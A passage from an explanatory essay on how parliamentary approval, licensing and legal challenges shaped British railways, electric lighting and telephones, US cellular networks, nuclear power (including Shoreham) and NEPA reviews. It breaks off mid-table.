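The committees were still rejecting about half of applicants. But at a constant rejection rate, a fivefold rise in applications produces a fivefold rise in approvals. Each committee compared the railways in its own group, and the House accepted nearly all the results. Nobody was responsible for deciding how many railways the country could afford at once. Peel had warned that so much building would drive up wages and prices and divert capital from other uses, but no committee could reject a sound local line on the ground that other committees had approved too many elsewhere.

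Mark Casson, an economic historian whom Esteves and Geisler Mesevage cite, estimates that 13,000 miles of track could have provided the same social benefits as the roughly 20,000 that Britain built. His estimate covers the whole network, so not all of the excess came from the boom, but it suggests that Parliament's approval was a poor guide to whether the country needed a line.

### Routes, monopolies and conditions

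Parliament had more influence over the network when it considered many schemes together. In 1864 promoters proposed 259 underground lines in and around London. The two Houses appointed a joint committee, which advised against many of the proposals and recommended what became the Circle Line. The power to refuse schemes helped Parliament plan a route that served the whole city.

A private act could also decide which company won. James Morrison, an MP, explained why in an 1836 speech quoted in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003). He said the first railway between two towns would normally take the best route, so any later competitor would have to build on worse ground. The first company could also cut its fares to scare off a rival, then raise them again. Morrison argued that building a second line merely to lower charges on the first would waste capital, since Parliament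 could limit those charges by law.

River companies, and later railways, accepted maximum tolls in return for their powers. Morrison thought it absurd to fix a railway's rates permanently while the technology was still improving, because the company could keep the whole benefit if its costs fell. He wanted every new act to let Parliament revise the charges at intervals, as it did for turnpike roads every 21 years. Parliament did not adopt the idea at the time.

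Once a company had obtained its act and spent its shareholders' money, any new demand from Parliament looked like a breach of contract. Lewis Dillwyn, an MP and a director of the Great Western, argued in 1870 that the companies had obtained their acts on conditions Parliament had considered carefully, and that it would be wrong to impose more. Parliament therefore had the most power to set terms before it approved a railway, but that was also when it knew least about how much the line would earn.

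## Did consent and licensing rules hold back electric light, telephones and mobile networks?

Parliament had found with railways, and then with gas and water companies, that it could do little to change a company's terms after granting its powers. So when the Electric Lighting Act 1882 let private companies supply the public, it gave each local council the right to buy the company's works after 21 years for little more than the value of the equipment. Hardly any company built a supply under the Act in its first six years, while electric lighting was spreading through American towns. Investors and engineers at the time blamed the Act, and historians have since offered other explanations.

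### The terms of 1882

An electricity company needed legal powers to lay cables under the streets. It could seek them through a private bill, as railway companies did. According to Hansard, Lord Sudeley, who presented the government's proposal to the House of Lords, put the cost of this at £10,000 or £20,000. The Act created two cheaper ways to get these powers through the Board of Trade. A licence lasted for up to seven years and required the council's consent. A provisional order could last indefinitely and did not require consent, but Parliament had to confirm it, and the council or anyone else with an interest could oppose it there.

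The dispute was over section 27, the purchase clause. After 21 years, the council had six months to demand a sale, and it got another chance every seven years. It would pay the market value of the land, buildings and plant in their current condition, with nothing for goodwill, profits or the sale being compulsory. Gordon, in *The State and Electrical Distribution*, summed up the bargain for investors as "heads they win, tails you lose." He had worked in electricity supply since it began and was writing for a collection of essays against socialism, so he was not neutral. But he thought the procedure for obtaining an order was entirely fair, and criticized the purchase clause instead.

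The government had first proposed a term of seven years, which a committee of MPs raised to 15 and the Lords raised to 21. According to Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible, accepted the longer term because he now expected some installations to cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, whereas the committee had had small experiments in mind. Lewis Dillwyn, the railway director who had defended his industry against new conditions in 1870, thought even 15 years too long because a monopoly would prevent improvements throughout that time. Lord Salisbury, by contrast, told the Lords that companies would bear all the risks and the public would take all the profits. Earlier in the same debate, Lord Camperdown had defended the clause by arguing that a company that disliked the terms need not go ahead.

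Ministers could cite the Tramways Act 1870 as a precedent, since it also let councils buy a company's works after 21 years. But Gordon noticed that a council could not run its own cars for profit on a tramway it bought, so the old company had a good chance of leasing the line back. If the council bought a power station, it could keep the business.

A company that expected to sell its works for less than it had spent on them had to save the difference out of its income. Suppose the works cost 100, the council will pay 20 for them, and savings earn 4 per cent a year. To accumulate the missing 80 in *n* years, the company must put aside

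80 × 0.04 / (1.04<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)

each year. That comes to 10.1 over seven years, 4.0 over 15 years, 2.5 over 21 years and 0.8 over 42 years. If investors wanted a yearly return of 5, a company with a 21-year term had to earn 7.5, and it had to do so while competing with gas. New equipment became harder to justify as the sale approached. With five years left, the company would have to put aside 14.8 a year for every 100 it spent. Gordon quotes an article in The Times that made both points without the arithmetic.

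### How many orders came to anything?

By 21 December 1882 the Board of Trade had received 109 applications for orders. Bloomfield and Bloomfield, in *The Eastern Electricity Board Area*, report that 69 succeeded and eight led to a working supply over the next decade.

Other accounts give different totals, mostly because they cover different dates or holders. Gordon counts 55 orders granted to companies in 1883, which would leave 14 for councils if he is describing the same round of applications. In February 1888 the President of the Board of Trade, Michael Hicks Beach, told MPs that companies had received 59 orders and councils 15 since the Act passed, making 74 in all. According to Hansard, he knew of none in use.

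His answer is consistent with the count of eight, because some holders started late. Brighton's council obtained an order in 1883 but set up a supply only after the Board of Trade threatened to revoke the order.

The accounts of 1886 are harder to reconcile. Van der Werf (2003) finds in a rough draft, *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934*, that one authorised supplier had started work by then. Gordon writes that the only company order still in force was for Birmingham, and that its holder had done nothing. The difference may be due to a Colchester company that began supplying electricity in 1884, attracted few customers, closed, and lost its order in 1885.

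Some companies operated without an order and ran their wires over rooftops. Gordon names Eastbourne, Brighton and the Grosvenor Gallery in London as the only places with a central power station in 1886. He overlooked Liverpool, where two engineers had founded a company in January 1883 that supplied hotels, theatres and homes from the city centre. Britain was still far behind the United States. Shiman, in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, cites a count of 25 British stations in 1889, against almost 2,000 American stations two years later.

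### The purchase clause and the Brush crash

Promoters applied despite the purchase clause. In August 1882, when the proposed term was still 15 years, the Lord Chancellor told the Lords that one company alone was ready to make 95 applications. But an application cost far less than a power station, so this enthusiasm is weak evidence that investors would have paid for the stations. By 1886, according to Gordon, financial advisers were unanimously telling clients to avoid anything electrical under the Act.

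Investors had another reason to be wary. In 1882 they put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures, and nearly half went to the Anglo-American Brush company and the smaller companies that had bought rights to its arc lamps. In August, the month the Act passed, Brush's directors paid the money from those rights to shareholders as a special dividend and gave themselves a bonus. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Brush's share price collapsed, and its licensees' shares fell too. Shares in the best licensee, run by the engineer Robert Hammond, dropped from £12 in June to £3 at the end of the year. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation.

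The crash and the Act came too close together to separate their effects by date alone, but the names on the applications help. In eastern England, ten companies applied for orders in 1882, and Bloomfield and Bloomfield found that nine were Brush subsidiaries. The Board granted six orders there, all of which lapsed or were given up without a lasting supply. A company whose parent had just squandered its money might well have failed to build under any law. If Brush had as large a share of applications elsewhere, its collapse explains many of the unused orders.

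Manufacturers also struggled to raise money, although the purchase clause did not apply to them. In 1883 the Maxim-Weston company, which made generators and lamps, had to offer new shares at a quarter of their face value. Edison and Swan's merged lamp company raised £44,630 at about the same time, so investors were still funding some electrical businesses. They seem to have preferred firms with a record of sales. The manufacturers' troubles are only partial evidence that the Act was not to blame, because fewer power stations meant fewer orders for generators.

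Hammond's experience also suggests that the crash did lasting damage. He had set up public supplies in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton without using the Act, and in September 1882 he switched from Brush's generators to better ones. He still could not find new investors and closed his company in 1885. Gordon argued that the crash had not mattered for long, because investors soon recover their nerve when they see a good opportunity.

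Investors had less to fear from the purchase clause than they thought. Councils took over 17 private suppliers before 1914, but only one sale was compulsory. The 14 suppliers that were not already in liquidation had earned their investors an average of 11.1 per cent a year. Liverpool's council paid £405,000 in 1896 for a company with a nominal capital of £250,000. But an investor in 1883 could not have known that councils would pay so well, and the average excludes the companies that failed.

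### Was gas too cheap to beat?

Electric light also had to compete with gas, which was much cheaper in Britain than in America. Shiman estimates that gas cost 79 cents per thousand cubic feet in London in 1883 and $2.25 in New York. Of the $1.46 difference, he attributes 21 cents to more expensive coal and labour in New York, 70 cents to higher profits and 55 cents to inefficiency and bribes. American gas companies therefore had plenty of room to cut their prices and drive out electric light, but they were slow to do so.

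Americans bought electric street lighting even though it cost more than gas. In a large American city, an arc lamp cost about 5 cents an hour to run and replaced about five gas lamps, so it cost about 1 cent an hour for each gas lamp replaced. A gas lamp burned five cubic feet an hour, which cost 0.75 cents when gas was $1.50 per thousand cubic feet. Electric light therefore cost a third more, but it gave about ten times as much light.

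Shiman estimates that a British firm could have run the same arc lamp for about 4.3 cents an hour, because coal and labour were cheaper. That is 0.86 cents for each gas lamp replaced. A gas lamp cost only 0.4 cents at London prices, so electric light would have cost more than twice as much. Consistent with this estimate, Chelsea's local authority received a bid for electric lighting that was double its gas bill.

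Price was only part of the explanation. In 1885 New York paid more than three times as much for arc lights as gas would have cost, partly because it installed so many of them. British towns that tried electric street lighting in 1882 mostly went back to gas, and London also rejected brighter gas lamps that cost three or four times as much as the old ones. Shiman concludes that British authorities cared more about cost and American cities more about quality, though he adds that American officials were worse at calculating what they were paying and more open to corruption. His comparison is mainly about arc lamps in streets. Hotels, theatres and wealthy households were willing to pay extra for the softer incandescent lamps, and the Liverpool company supported itself by serving these customers.

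Cheap gas also doesn't explain the timing of the recovery, since British gas had been cheap throughout. Supply companies began selling shares again in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to amend the Act, and many had been waiting for the change. This is good evidence that the purchase clause was holding back some investment by then, though the technology had improved too. According to Hansard, one peer claimed in 1888 that an electrician who would have hesitated to supply a house a mile away in 1882 would now supply houses 30 miles away. Most plausibly, the Brush crash destroyed many of the companies that obtained the first orders, and the purchase clause then discouraged others from replacing them. Cheap gas limited the market for both groups of companies.

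### A longer term and a new veto

The Electric Lighting Act 1888 doubled the term to 42 years and gave councils a further chance to buy every ten years after that. Van der Werf writes that the price would now include prospective profits, but Gordon reports that the Act kept the old formula and added only that the valuer should consider whether the works were ready for immediate use. Gordon is probably right, because he was describing a law then in force. Also, Lord Thurlow, who promoted a bill to extend the term, had offered to drop payment for goodwill because it had aroused much opposition.

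The 1888 Act also required the Board of Trade to get the council's consent before granting an order, a power councils had lacked in 1882, unless the Board overrode the council and stated its reasons. It overrode some councils in 1889, and an MP complained in Hansard that the House had to vote on the orders before it could consider the Board's report. By March 1890 the Board was telling promoters that they had to produce the council's consent by a fixed date to proceed, although Hicks Beach said in Hansard that he would still consider exceptional cases.

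Companies seem rarely to have obtained an order without the council's written consent. Gordon writes that none did in the parliamentary session before his essay. In Barrow-in-Furness, a company canvassed the town and found enough customers to justify a power station. The council, which owned the gasworks, objected that there was no demand, and the Board of Trade refused the order.

Councils could also obtain an order themselves and then not use it, which kept companies out. From about 1890 the Board let them transfer such orders to a company for payment. Gordon feared that councils with gasworks would demand impossible terms, but the arrangement sometimes worked. Cambridge's council transferred its order to a company, and the town had a public supply by 1892.

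No local authority in London owned a gasworks, and by 1890 companies had orders for most of its important parishes and were laying cables. Outside London, where many councils sold gas, Gordon found that hardly anyone had started. Both areas had the same 42-year term, so the contrast suggests that councils did hold up electricity to protect their gas revenue. But London also had far more rich customers in a small area, which would have attracted companies anyway.

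A willing council did not guarantee a quick start either. In Ipswich, a Brush company obtained an order in 1883 and lost it two years later, Parliament rejected another company's application in 1890, and a further order lapsed in 1893. The council obtained its own order in 1897 but did not open a power station until 1903.

The need for local consent also fragmented Britain's electricity supply. Van der Werf explains that promoters usually applied to supply an area under a single council, so the country got hundreds of small systems. Engineers chose different currents and voltages, and alternating-current systems ran at anything from 25 to 100 cycles a second. Small systems were adequate at first, when power could not travel far, but the boundaries became a greater handicap as larger generators and long-distance transmission became cheaper. The councils had mostly used their veto one town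 at a time, and none had reason to consider what a national network would need.

### Telephones and the telegraph monopoly

Telephone companies also ran their wires over London's rooftops, but they needed permission from a different authority. The Telegraph Act 1869 had given the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, a monopoly on sending telegrams for payment. When the Edison Telephone Company opened an exchange in London, the government sued to stop it.

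In *Attorney General v Edison Telephone Company* (1880), the company argued that Parliament could not have meant its 1869 law to cover an invention that did not yet exist, and that a telephone carried a person's voice instead of a coded signal. The High Court ruled against the company, holding that the legal definition of a telegraph covered any apparatus that sent messages by electrical signals, so a telephone conversation counted as a telegram.

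Companies had already opened telephone exchanges without a licence, but the ruling required them to get one from the Post Office, whose telegraph business they threatened. The Post Office granted licences in return for a tenth of the companies' receipts, and at first it restricted each company to a limited area. In 1884 it lifted that restriction and let companies build trunk lines between towns, then bought the trunk lines in the 1890s. The main licences expired at the end of 1911, when the Post Office took over most of the remaining system.

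The licences taxed and restricted the telephone companies but did not shut them down. It is hard to say how much growth the licences prevented, because the companies also lacked a general right to put wires under the streets, and their customers already had a cheap post and telegraph service. The fixed expiry date probably discouraged investment in the final years, just as the purchase clause would make an electricity company hesitate to replace its generators.

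### The wait for cellular licences in the United States

Mobile telephones needed radio spectrum, which American companies could use only with permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 1947 engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, outlined a way to serve many callers with few frequencies. A company would divide a city into small areas, or cells, each with a weak transmitter, instead of covering the whole city from one powerful transmitter. Cells far enough apart could then use the same frequencies at the same time.

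The FCC opened a proceeding on cellular telephone service in 1968 and provisionally set aside spectrum in 1970. It then had to decide how much spectrum to take from television, whether AT&T should have a monopoly, and how to choose among rival applicants. In 1981 it settled on two licences in each area, one reserved for the local telephone company. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983. Licensees also needed local permission for their masts, and governments later set deadlines for those decisions.

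The FCC was responsible for at most part of the 36 years between the idea of a cellular network and its launch. Such a network has to pass a moving caller from one cell to the next without dropping the call, and in 1947 nobody had the electronics to do that cheaply. It is easier to blame the licensing process for the delay after 1970.

*Estimate of the Loss to the United States Caused by the FCC's Delay in Licensing Cellular Telecommunications* (Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley, 1991) put the loss at $86 billion in 1990 dollars. It compared actual events with a scenario in which the FCC went straight from its 1970 decision to issuing licences, so that service could have started in 1973. The estimate therefore depends on how many people would have bought a mobile telephone in the 1970s, and at what price. Even in 1984, Motorola's first commercial handheld model cost nearly $4,000.

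Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, approached the question through demand. He used data from American cities to estimate how much subscriptions fell when prices rose, and then calculated how much more customers would have been willing to pay than they did. If demand is a straight line, that surplus is

*S* = *pq* / 2*e*,

where *p* is the price, *q* is the number of subscriptions and *e* is the percentage fall in subscriptions when the price rises by 1 per cent. If customers spend 10 billion a year and *e* is 0.5, the surplus is also 10 billion a year. Hausman's estimates for the mid-1990s came to tens of billions of dollars a year.

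The method values an established service reasonably well, although it has to assume how people would respond to prices far higher than any observed. It measures the loss from delay less reliably. The few people who could afford an early car telephone would have lost much less from a year without service in 1975 than the millions of subscribers would have in 1994. But if an earlier start would have brought forward the network's whole growth, the delay meant that Americans lost something every year until the actual network caught up.

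Launch dates in other countries help test the assumption that American service could have started in 1973. Japan opened a commercial cellular network in Tokyo in 1979, and the Nordic countries followed in 1981. A 1973 launch would have put the United States six years ahead of Japan, which is possible but optimistic. Measured against Tokyo, the American launch was about four years late, and a four-year delay would have cost considerably less than a ten-year one. This comparison may understate the FCC's delay, however, because Japan and the Nordic countries left the decision to state telephone monopolies, which had their own reasons to be slow.

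## What part did hearings and lawsuits play in the stalling of nuclear power?

An American utility that wanted a nuclear reactor needed two federal licences, one to build the plant and another to run it, and opponents could contest both. A cellular company, by contrast, could start selling calls as soon as it had a licence and a network. Ehrlich (1979) reports in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that utilities ordered about 30 reactors a year between 1972 and 1974, but cancelled more than they ordered in 1975 and 1976. Planning and building a reactor took six or seven years in the late 1960s, but ten or eleven by 1979.

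Supporters of nuclear power often blamed the licensing process for delays. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* put the total time at 12 to 15 years and claimed that regulation accounted for the vast majority of it. Ehrlich's figures suggest that regulation played a much smaller role, and that objectors played an even smaller one.

### Two licences for one reactor

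A nuclear plant needed a construction permit and later an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. To get a construction permit, a utility submitted a preliminary safety report and an environmental report. The agency's staff usually replied with several hundred questions, and a separate committee of 15 experts reported on the reactor's safety. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing, in which neighbours and campaign groups could take part as "intervenors". As the plant neared completion, the utility applied for an operating licence, and the board could hold a second hearing if an interested party asked for one.

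The second licence was needed because engineers had designed only 30 to 35 per cent of a typical reactor when the board considered the construction permit, so nobody could yet say whether the finished plant would be safe. But by the second hearing the utility had spent nearly all the money. Ehrlich estimates that a month's delay before the construction permit cost $8.9 million for a large reactor, only $250,000 of it interest. Shoreham, a plant on Long Island, had carrying costs of about $30 million a month once it was substantially complete, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991). Shoreham was exceptionally expensive, but the owner of any finished reactor awaiting its licence had to pay interest on its whole cost while earning nothing from it.

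The money already spent on a plant also made it harder for objectors to get it refused. Ehrlich explains that environmental studies counted only the cost of completing a half-built plant, which made every alternative look expensive by comparison. Objectors at the second hearing therefore had a better chance of delaying a plant than of stopping it.

Few operating licence reviews seem to have caused much delay before 1979. NRC witnesses told Congress in 1975 that these reviews were not delaying plants, and Ehrlich expected combining the two licences to save negligible time.

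### What the courts required of the regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission had been slow to apply NEPA, the environmental review law. Its licensing boards considered effects other than radiation only if someone raised them, and the commission relied on other agencies' standards for matters such as water pollution. Opponents of a plant under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged these rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that courts could make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. The court said the commission had to examine the environmental effects itself, rather than "sit back, like an umpire", and weigh them against each plant's benefits.

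The average construction permit review rose from 21 months for permits issued in 1971 to 35 months for those issued in 1972. It fell to 25 months by 1976, then jumped to 39 in 1977. The ruling was only one reason for the backlog. Commissioner William Doub also blamed a surge in orders, more public intervention and the technical problems of larger reactors. *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction* (Messing, 1978) reports that the average time to produce an environmental impact statement fell from about 23 months in 1970 to 10 in 1973, so the agency learned to do the new work fairly quickly.

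The Supreme Court later limited what judges could demand. The Natural Resources Defense Council had challenged the licence of the Vermont Yankee reactor, arguing that the commission had not properly considered the reactor's radioactive waste. The commission had dealt with waste through a general rule for all reactors, and had let objectors comment on the rule but not cross-examine its experts. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate. It also sent back the construction permit for a plant at Midland, Michigan, partly because the commission had not considered whether saving energy could make the plant unnecessary.

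In April 1978 the justices unanimously reversed both judgments and criticised "judicial intervention run riot", as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) recounts. Courts could still annul a licence if the agency broke the law or ignored important evidence, but they could not add to the hearing rights Congress required. Beatson, in *A British View of Vermont Yankee*, quotes Justice William Rehnquist's statement that the choice of procedures belonged mainly to the agencies.

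The Midland plant's owner won in court but still abandoned the plant in 1984, after a building had sunk into poorly compacted soil and the cost had risen to several billion dollars.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in April 1965 that it would build a nuclear plant for $65 million to $75 million. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) traces how that estimate rose. By 1969 LILCO had settled on an 820-megawatt reactor, about 50 percent larger than its earlier choice, which it expected to finish in 1975 for $217 million. By the time it received its construction permit in 1973, it expected the plant to cost $560 million. It eventually reported a cost of $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in carrying costs.

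LILCO blamed most of the increase on stricter federal requirements. *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, 1987) describes many faults that state utility regulators found in the company's management. LILCO had enlarged the reactor without enlarging the structure around it, so workers got in one another's way. In 1977 they spent 21 per cent of their time on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5 per cent. The regulators ruled that LILCO could not charge its customers for $1.395 billion of the cost.

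Litigation had contributed to the delay indirectly. Two weeks after the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, LILCO told its engineers to stop work indefinitely, when they had finished only 55 per cent of the design. Planning did not resume until September 1972. The regulators thought the stoppage was unwise because LILCO had not studied the likely effects of stopping and could have used the time to adapt the design to the new rules.

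The plant's opponents gained a much stronger veto point after part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Local emergency plans had been voluntary until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Planning* (1980) required utilities to submit state and local plans along with their own. A county could then leave a utility without a plan it needed for its licence by refusing to write one.

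In 1983, the year the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished major construction of its Shoreham nuclear plant, Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that residents could not be evacuated safely, according to a letter in Newsday. Drivers could leave Long Island only at its western end, through New York City, and the roads were already congested. LILCO wrote its own emergency plan, to be carried out mostly by its employees. Federal agencies scheduled a drill for 13 February 1986, in which federal officials would play the county officials who refused to attend. The county then made it a crime to play those roles without its approval.

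In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a memo he wrote as a White House lawyer, the future Chief Justice Roberts (1986) considered whether the federal government could sue. President Ronald Reagan had assured a local congressman in 1984 that his administration did not favour overriding state and local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts argued that Reagan's assurance did not rule out a lawsuit, because the county was rejecting any possible plan rather than objecting to a particular one. Three days before the drill, a federal court ruled that federal law preempted the county's law (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

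In October 1987 the NRC unanimously changed its rules so that licensing boards could approve an emergency plan written by the utility alone, according to Education Week (1987). The boards could assume that in an emergency local officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow the utility's plan. Massachusetts challenged the rule because it was trying to block Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, by refusing to take part in emergency planning. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in September 1988 (*Massachusetts v. United States*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1989).

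The county could no longer block the licence, but the state government still regulated LILCO's prices. In 1986 the legislature had also created the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that could buy the company, compulsorily if necessary, and close the plant. Under a settlement signed in February 1989, LILCO agreed to hand over Shoreham for $1, and the state agreed to help restore the company's finances, partly through a temporary 5.4 per cent price rise. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April, after LILCO had promised never to use it. Richard Kessel, a former head of the power authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have opened if not for the deal.

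Shoreham had run at no more than 5 per cent of its capacity, in tests that began in 1985. The tests made the plant radioactive, and dismantling it cost $181.5 million. In 1994 LILCO's average household customer was still paying an extra $424 a year for the plant.

The county's refusal came too late to explain most of the $5.6 billion, but it helped keep the plant closed while LILCO was losing public support. Customers were angry at its slow repairs after Hurricane Gloria in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made them more afraid of nuclear power. Seabrook faced a similar refusal to plan an evacuation, and its main owner went bankrupt in 1988. But New Hampshire's government supported the plant, which received its licence and began commercial operation in 1990. The difference suggests that Shoreham's fate depended mainly on the state's ability to buy LILCO or bargain with it, though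 the five years of delay greatly weakened the company's position.

### Open and closed governments

Anti-nuclear movements grew in many countries, with different results. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. He considered how open each country's politics was to new demands, which depended on factors such as the number of parties, the legislature's independence and interest groups' access to officials. He also considered how well each government could carry out its policies. A centralised state with control over industry and little interference from courts could do this well.

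In France, protesters had few official ways to influence policy, so they relied more on confrontation, and the strong government kept building reactors. Sweden also had a strong government, but its political system was more open to objectors. Parties took up the opponents' cause, and after a referendum in 1980 parliament limited the programme to 12 reactors and planned to close them by 2010.

West Germany's political system was relatively closed to opponents of nuclear power, but its federal structure and powerful courts made policy hard to carry out. They occupied sites and won court orders that halted construction. The American system was open to opponents, and policy was similarly hard to carry out. Objectors there made heavy use of hearings and lawsuits, and the country had long delays without a national decision for or against nuclear power.

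If Kitschelt is right, openness alone does not produce delay. Sweden let objectors influence the decision and then carried it out, while West Germany gave them less influence but, like the United States, had trouble getting reactors built. But he had only one country for each combination of openness and strength, so some other difference between the countries could explain the results. France, for example, had a state-owned utility and little domestic oil, while many American utilities were private companies that could burn cheap coal.

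A larger comparison of 18 countries before Chernobyl found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion and conflict within the governing elite. Kolb adds in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* that each factor's importance depended on the movement's goals.

### How much delay did objectors cause?

Ehrlich studied the periods before and after a utility received its construction permit separately. In a sample of 24 projects, the period before the permit lasted an average of ten months longer than the NRC's 21-month target. He attributed about six months of the delay to disagreements over safety and environmental standards and about six to public participation. The total exceeds ten because the two causes often overlapped, as when an intervenor raised a safety problem that the staff then had to study.

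The average delay of six months attributed to the public may hide large differences between projects. Ehrlich lists public participation as a source of delay in only six of the 24. If the average covers all 24, those six must have lost an average of about two years, unless informal objections delayed some of the others.

After the permit, 84 reactors under construction had fallen 26 months behind schedule on average by August 1977. Ehrlich divides this delay by cause:

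| Cause | Average delay per reactor |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 months |
| Difficulty raising money | 5.0 months |
| Government, courts and referendums | 5.0 months |
| Problems managing construction | 4.7 months |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 months |
| Unknown | 2.3 months |

The NRC accounted for only about two of the five months in the third row. The other three came from court decisions, referendums and other public bodies. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants, and a company there had to postpone two reactors.

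Those three months and the six before the permit make up about nine of the 36 months of delay, or a quarter. That is a rough upper estimate of the delay objectors caused, because some of the six months would have been spent on safety disputes anyway, and not every decision by a court or public body came from an objection. But Ehrlich measured delay against schedules that had already grown longer. Reviews had taken 7 to 14 months for permits issued between 1966 and 1968, so any time objectors had added to the 21-month target is not counted as delay. The construction figures will also have risen later, since the average reactor in the sample was only 27 per cent complete.

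Messing's review found even less delay from lawsuits. Utilities reported 261 months of delay for nuclear plants due to start in 1973. They attributed 84 of those months to poor labour productivity, 68 to late equipment, 23 to changes in regulation and 9 to legal challenges. Messing worked for an environmental group, but the figures came from the utilities, which had little reason to understate the delays that opponents caused. However, most of these plants had received their construction permits before *Calvert Cliffs*, so they avoided the worst of the licensing backlog.

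### Demand, interest and safety rules

Falling demand forecasts accounted for more construction delay than any other cause in Ehrlich's study. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973, and a utility that expected this growth to continue would plan for demand to nearly double in ten years. At 3 per cent a year, demand would rise by only 34 per cent, and the utility would need about a third as much new capacity. Many utilities still had reactors on order when they revised their forecasts. Some may have welcomed a slow licensing review because it delayed a plant they did not yet need.

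Interest rates also rose sharply, and they made every month of delay more expensive. If a utility spends a total of *C* evenly over *t* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, compounded continuously, the plant has cost

*C* × (e<sup>*rt*</sup> − 1) / *rt*

by the time it opens. Interest adds 20 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build at a rate of 6 per cent. If construction takes ten years at the same rate, interest adds 37 per cent. At 12 per cent, it adds 46 per cent over six years and 93 per cent over ten. Much of the increase therefore comes from the combination of slow construction and expensive money, and it makes little sense to assign all of it to one or the other.

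Ehrlich considered whether uncertainty over licensing had caused some of the financial delays by frightening lenders. He found that most of these delays had begun in late 1974 and early 1975, when capital was scarce throughout the economy. New York's utility regulators had also found that a utility's choice between coal and nuclear fuel did not affect the price of its securities.

Changes in safety rules raised costs in ways that delay figures do not fully capture. Engineers had to redesign parts of reactors, and builders sometimes had to alter finished work. Some changes were cheap compared with a reactor that cost over $1.2 billion. For example, new fire rules after an accident at Browns Ferry, Alabama, cost about $1 million per reactor. Others, such as changes to emergency cooling systems, often delayed licensing reviews. Intervenors had pressed for some of these improvements, so they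 influenced costs beyond the months they spent in hearings.

Three Mile Island led to many more changes, and the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. Ehrlich's data end before the accident, so they leave out some of the most expensive years of construction. But the accident cannot have started the industry's decline, because cancellations had overtaken new orders four years earlier.

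### One licence and fixed deadlines

The NRC introduced a combined licence in 1989, the year of the Shoreham settlement, and Congress confirmed it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. A utility could now get permission to build and operate a reactor before starting construction. Objectors could demand a hearing near the end of construction only if they had evidence that the plant did not meet the standards in its licence. The change removed much of the risk of a second hearing, but utilities were slow to use it. GAO, the congressional auditor, recorded that nobody had yet applied for a new plant after the 1992 law, and applications did not begin until 2007.

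The first plants to use the combined licence still ran into trouble. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. Their owners had expected to spend about $14 billion and open them in 2016 and 2017. No late hearing held them up, but they opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also received combined licences in 2012, and their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Both projects suffered from unfinished designs, faulty components and poor management, much as Shoreham had.

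Congress and the White House have since tried to shorten the review before construction. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 gave the NRC 25 months to decide on a combined licence for a reactor that uses an already licensed design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and finish the necessary rules by November 2026. Neither measure grants a licence automatically if the NRC misses its deadline.

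Some reviews have already become faster. In May 2025 the NRC approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor after a review of less than two years, slightly ahead of schedule. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of the original timetable. TerraPower chose the old two-step process, which lets a company start building before finishing the design, so it will need a separate operating licence. It aims to finish the plant around 2030.

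## How much do environmental reviews and lawsuits delay projects today?

For large American projects, the environmental review usually takes longer than any lawsuit that follows it. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) report that federal agencies took a median of 3.6 years and an average of 4.5 years to complete an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2017. A quarter of the statements took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six. The median NEPA lawsuit lasted 23 months, and most projects never faced one.

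These figures measure elapsed time rather than delay. A study may pause while the developer changes its plans or the agency waits for funds, and recent research seldom breaks down the time by cause the way Ehrlich did for nuclear plants. Nearly all the data also come from before Congress set deadlines for reviews in 2023 and the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies in 2025, so projects starting now may move faster.

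### Which large projects end up in court

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, followed 355 projects for which agencies published a final impact statement between 2010 and mid-2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits over each project before it was built, including those that were settled. They found suits against 100 projects, or 28 per cent. Opponents claimed a violation of NEPA in 89 of these, relied only on other federal laws in seven, and relied only on state environmental law in four.

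| Type of project | Number | Share sued | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
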